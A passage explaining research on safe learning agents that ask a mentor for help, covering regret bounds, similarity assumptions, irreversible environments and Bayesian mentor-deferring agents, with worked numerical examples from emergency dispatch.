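Convergence slows further with more features. With ten features, the regret bound falls to 0.01 only after about $10^{91}$ rounds. The theorem therefore shows that safe and eventually independent learning is possible, but it gives no practical guarantee for a system of realistic size. An actual program could do much better than its worst-case bound, but showing that would require a different method.

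### Similar inputs, known policies and a safe mentor

Local generalization depends on how one measures similarity. If spots on an X-ray suddenly become dangerous at 3 mm, then 2.9 mm and 3.1 mm are close in size but very different in risk. Plaut and colleagues reply that a suitable encoding would place these two cases far apart, and that the learner needs to know only the distances, not the encoding or $L$. But to get the distances right in this example, whoever supplies them would have to know that the danger begins at 3 mm. Plaut and colleagues argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs is easier than constructing a full encoding, though still far from trivial.

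Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the learner would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner making sublinearly many queries can't do this in general, even if the policy class has finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth.

The assumption about the policy class is demanding too. If the best policy in the class disagrees with the mentor on 1 per cent of calls, the learner may make about 10,000 mistakes over a million rounds. Each mistake adds up to 0.4 per cent of risk, so the regret can reach 40. Longer runs make this worse, because the number of mistakes now grows faster than the risk from each one shrinks. A very large class is more likely to contain the mentor's policy, but the algorithm has to update every policy on its list. For the million-round example, the paper's upper bound on the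 list's length is 2.6 million policies if the VC dimension is 1 and about $10^{64}$ if it is 10.

Smoothness can fail in an emergency. If a week-long flood confines the inputs to a thousandth of their usual region, $\sigma$ is at most 0.001, and the regret bound becomes at least a thousand times larger. A finite Littlestone dimension removes the need for smoothness, but even simple threshold rules have an infinite Littlestone dimension. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a finite VC dimension is enough when an adversary can choose the inputs freely.

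Regret is also measured against the mentor, so the learner is only about as safe as she is. If she makes a fatal error on one call in 100,000, her chance of making a million calls without one is about 1 in 22,000. The paper argues that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, people should perhaps avoid the application.

The model also assumes that the mentor's policy never changes and depends only on the program's inputs. A real dispatcher may hear panic in a caller's voice that those inputs don't capture. She may also make more errors when she is tired or overwhelmed, as during a flood.

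### Irreversible environments

The formula so far scores the mentor on the inputs that the learner's own actions led to. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* removes this restriction. The learner's actions now affect which state comes next, some states may be impossible to leave, and nobody resets the process. There can be infinitely many states, so the learner may never see the same one twice.

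The learner now has to earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's, when both start in the same state and then follow their own paths. If the learner enters "hell" while the mentor would have gone to "heaven", the difference in their rewards adds to regret in every later round. The mentor replaces the prior knowledge that Liaw and Plaut give their learner.

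Plaut, Liévano-Karim, Zhu and Russell prove that regret and the number of queries can both be sublinear in this setting, which answers a question left open in the earlier paper. To get an algorithm that avoids catastrophe, they take any ordinary online learning algorithm that sees the correct answer in every round, convert it into one that sees answers only when it asks, and add the familiarity check.

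The last step needs no change to the algorithm. Because the learner never sees the payoffs, its safety guarantee has to hold for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. To be safe under all of them, the learner has to behave almost like the mentor, so it also earns almost the same reward. The proof separately bounds the reward lost by reaching worse states and the reward lost by choosing worse actions.

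With two features, the regret is of order $T^{5/6}$, or 100,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the mentor earns a reward of 1 in every round, a learner that enters hell at the start loses a million. The bound therefore allows up to a 10 per cent chance of this. It also allows a learner to be certain to enter hell in the last 100,000 rounds, because it can then lose at most 100,000. As with the delivery robot, the reward has to include any harm that continues after the run ends.

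### Bayesian learners with a mentor

Earlier learners with mentors mostly relied on Bayesian inference. Such a learner assigns a prior probability to each possible environment, updates these probabilities as it observes more, and uses them to decide when to ask. The true environment, or something close to it, must be among the possibilities, and the updates must be feasible to compute. Vanessa Kosoy's 2019 version assumes finitely many states and hypotheses, but its learner can outdo its mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* explains that this learner's reward approaches the best possible if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's 2020 work concentrates on safety, and its reward guarantee measures the learner's performance only from the states it has reached.

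*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a Bayesian agent with a universal prior, which gives some probability to every computable environment. The agent hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes its own plan risky. The paper proves that the agent has sublinear regret relative to the best of several mentors. It also proves that the agent's own planning won't trigger any given low-complexity event, roughly one with a short description, until a mentor has triggered it.

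An ambulance driving into a flooded underpass might be such an event. The agent wouldn't cause it by its own planning as long as no mentor had, but a single lapse by a mentor would end that protection. An accident that takes a long description, such as a rare combination of faults, may fall outside the guarantee. The agent is also idealised, and the paper leaves two problems to future work: finding versions a computer could run, and stopping the agent from creating unsafe successors.
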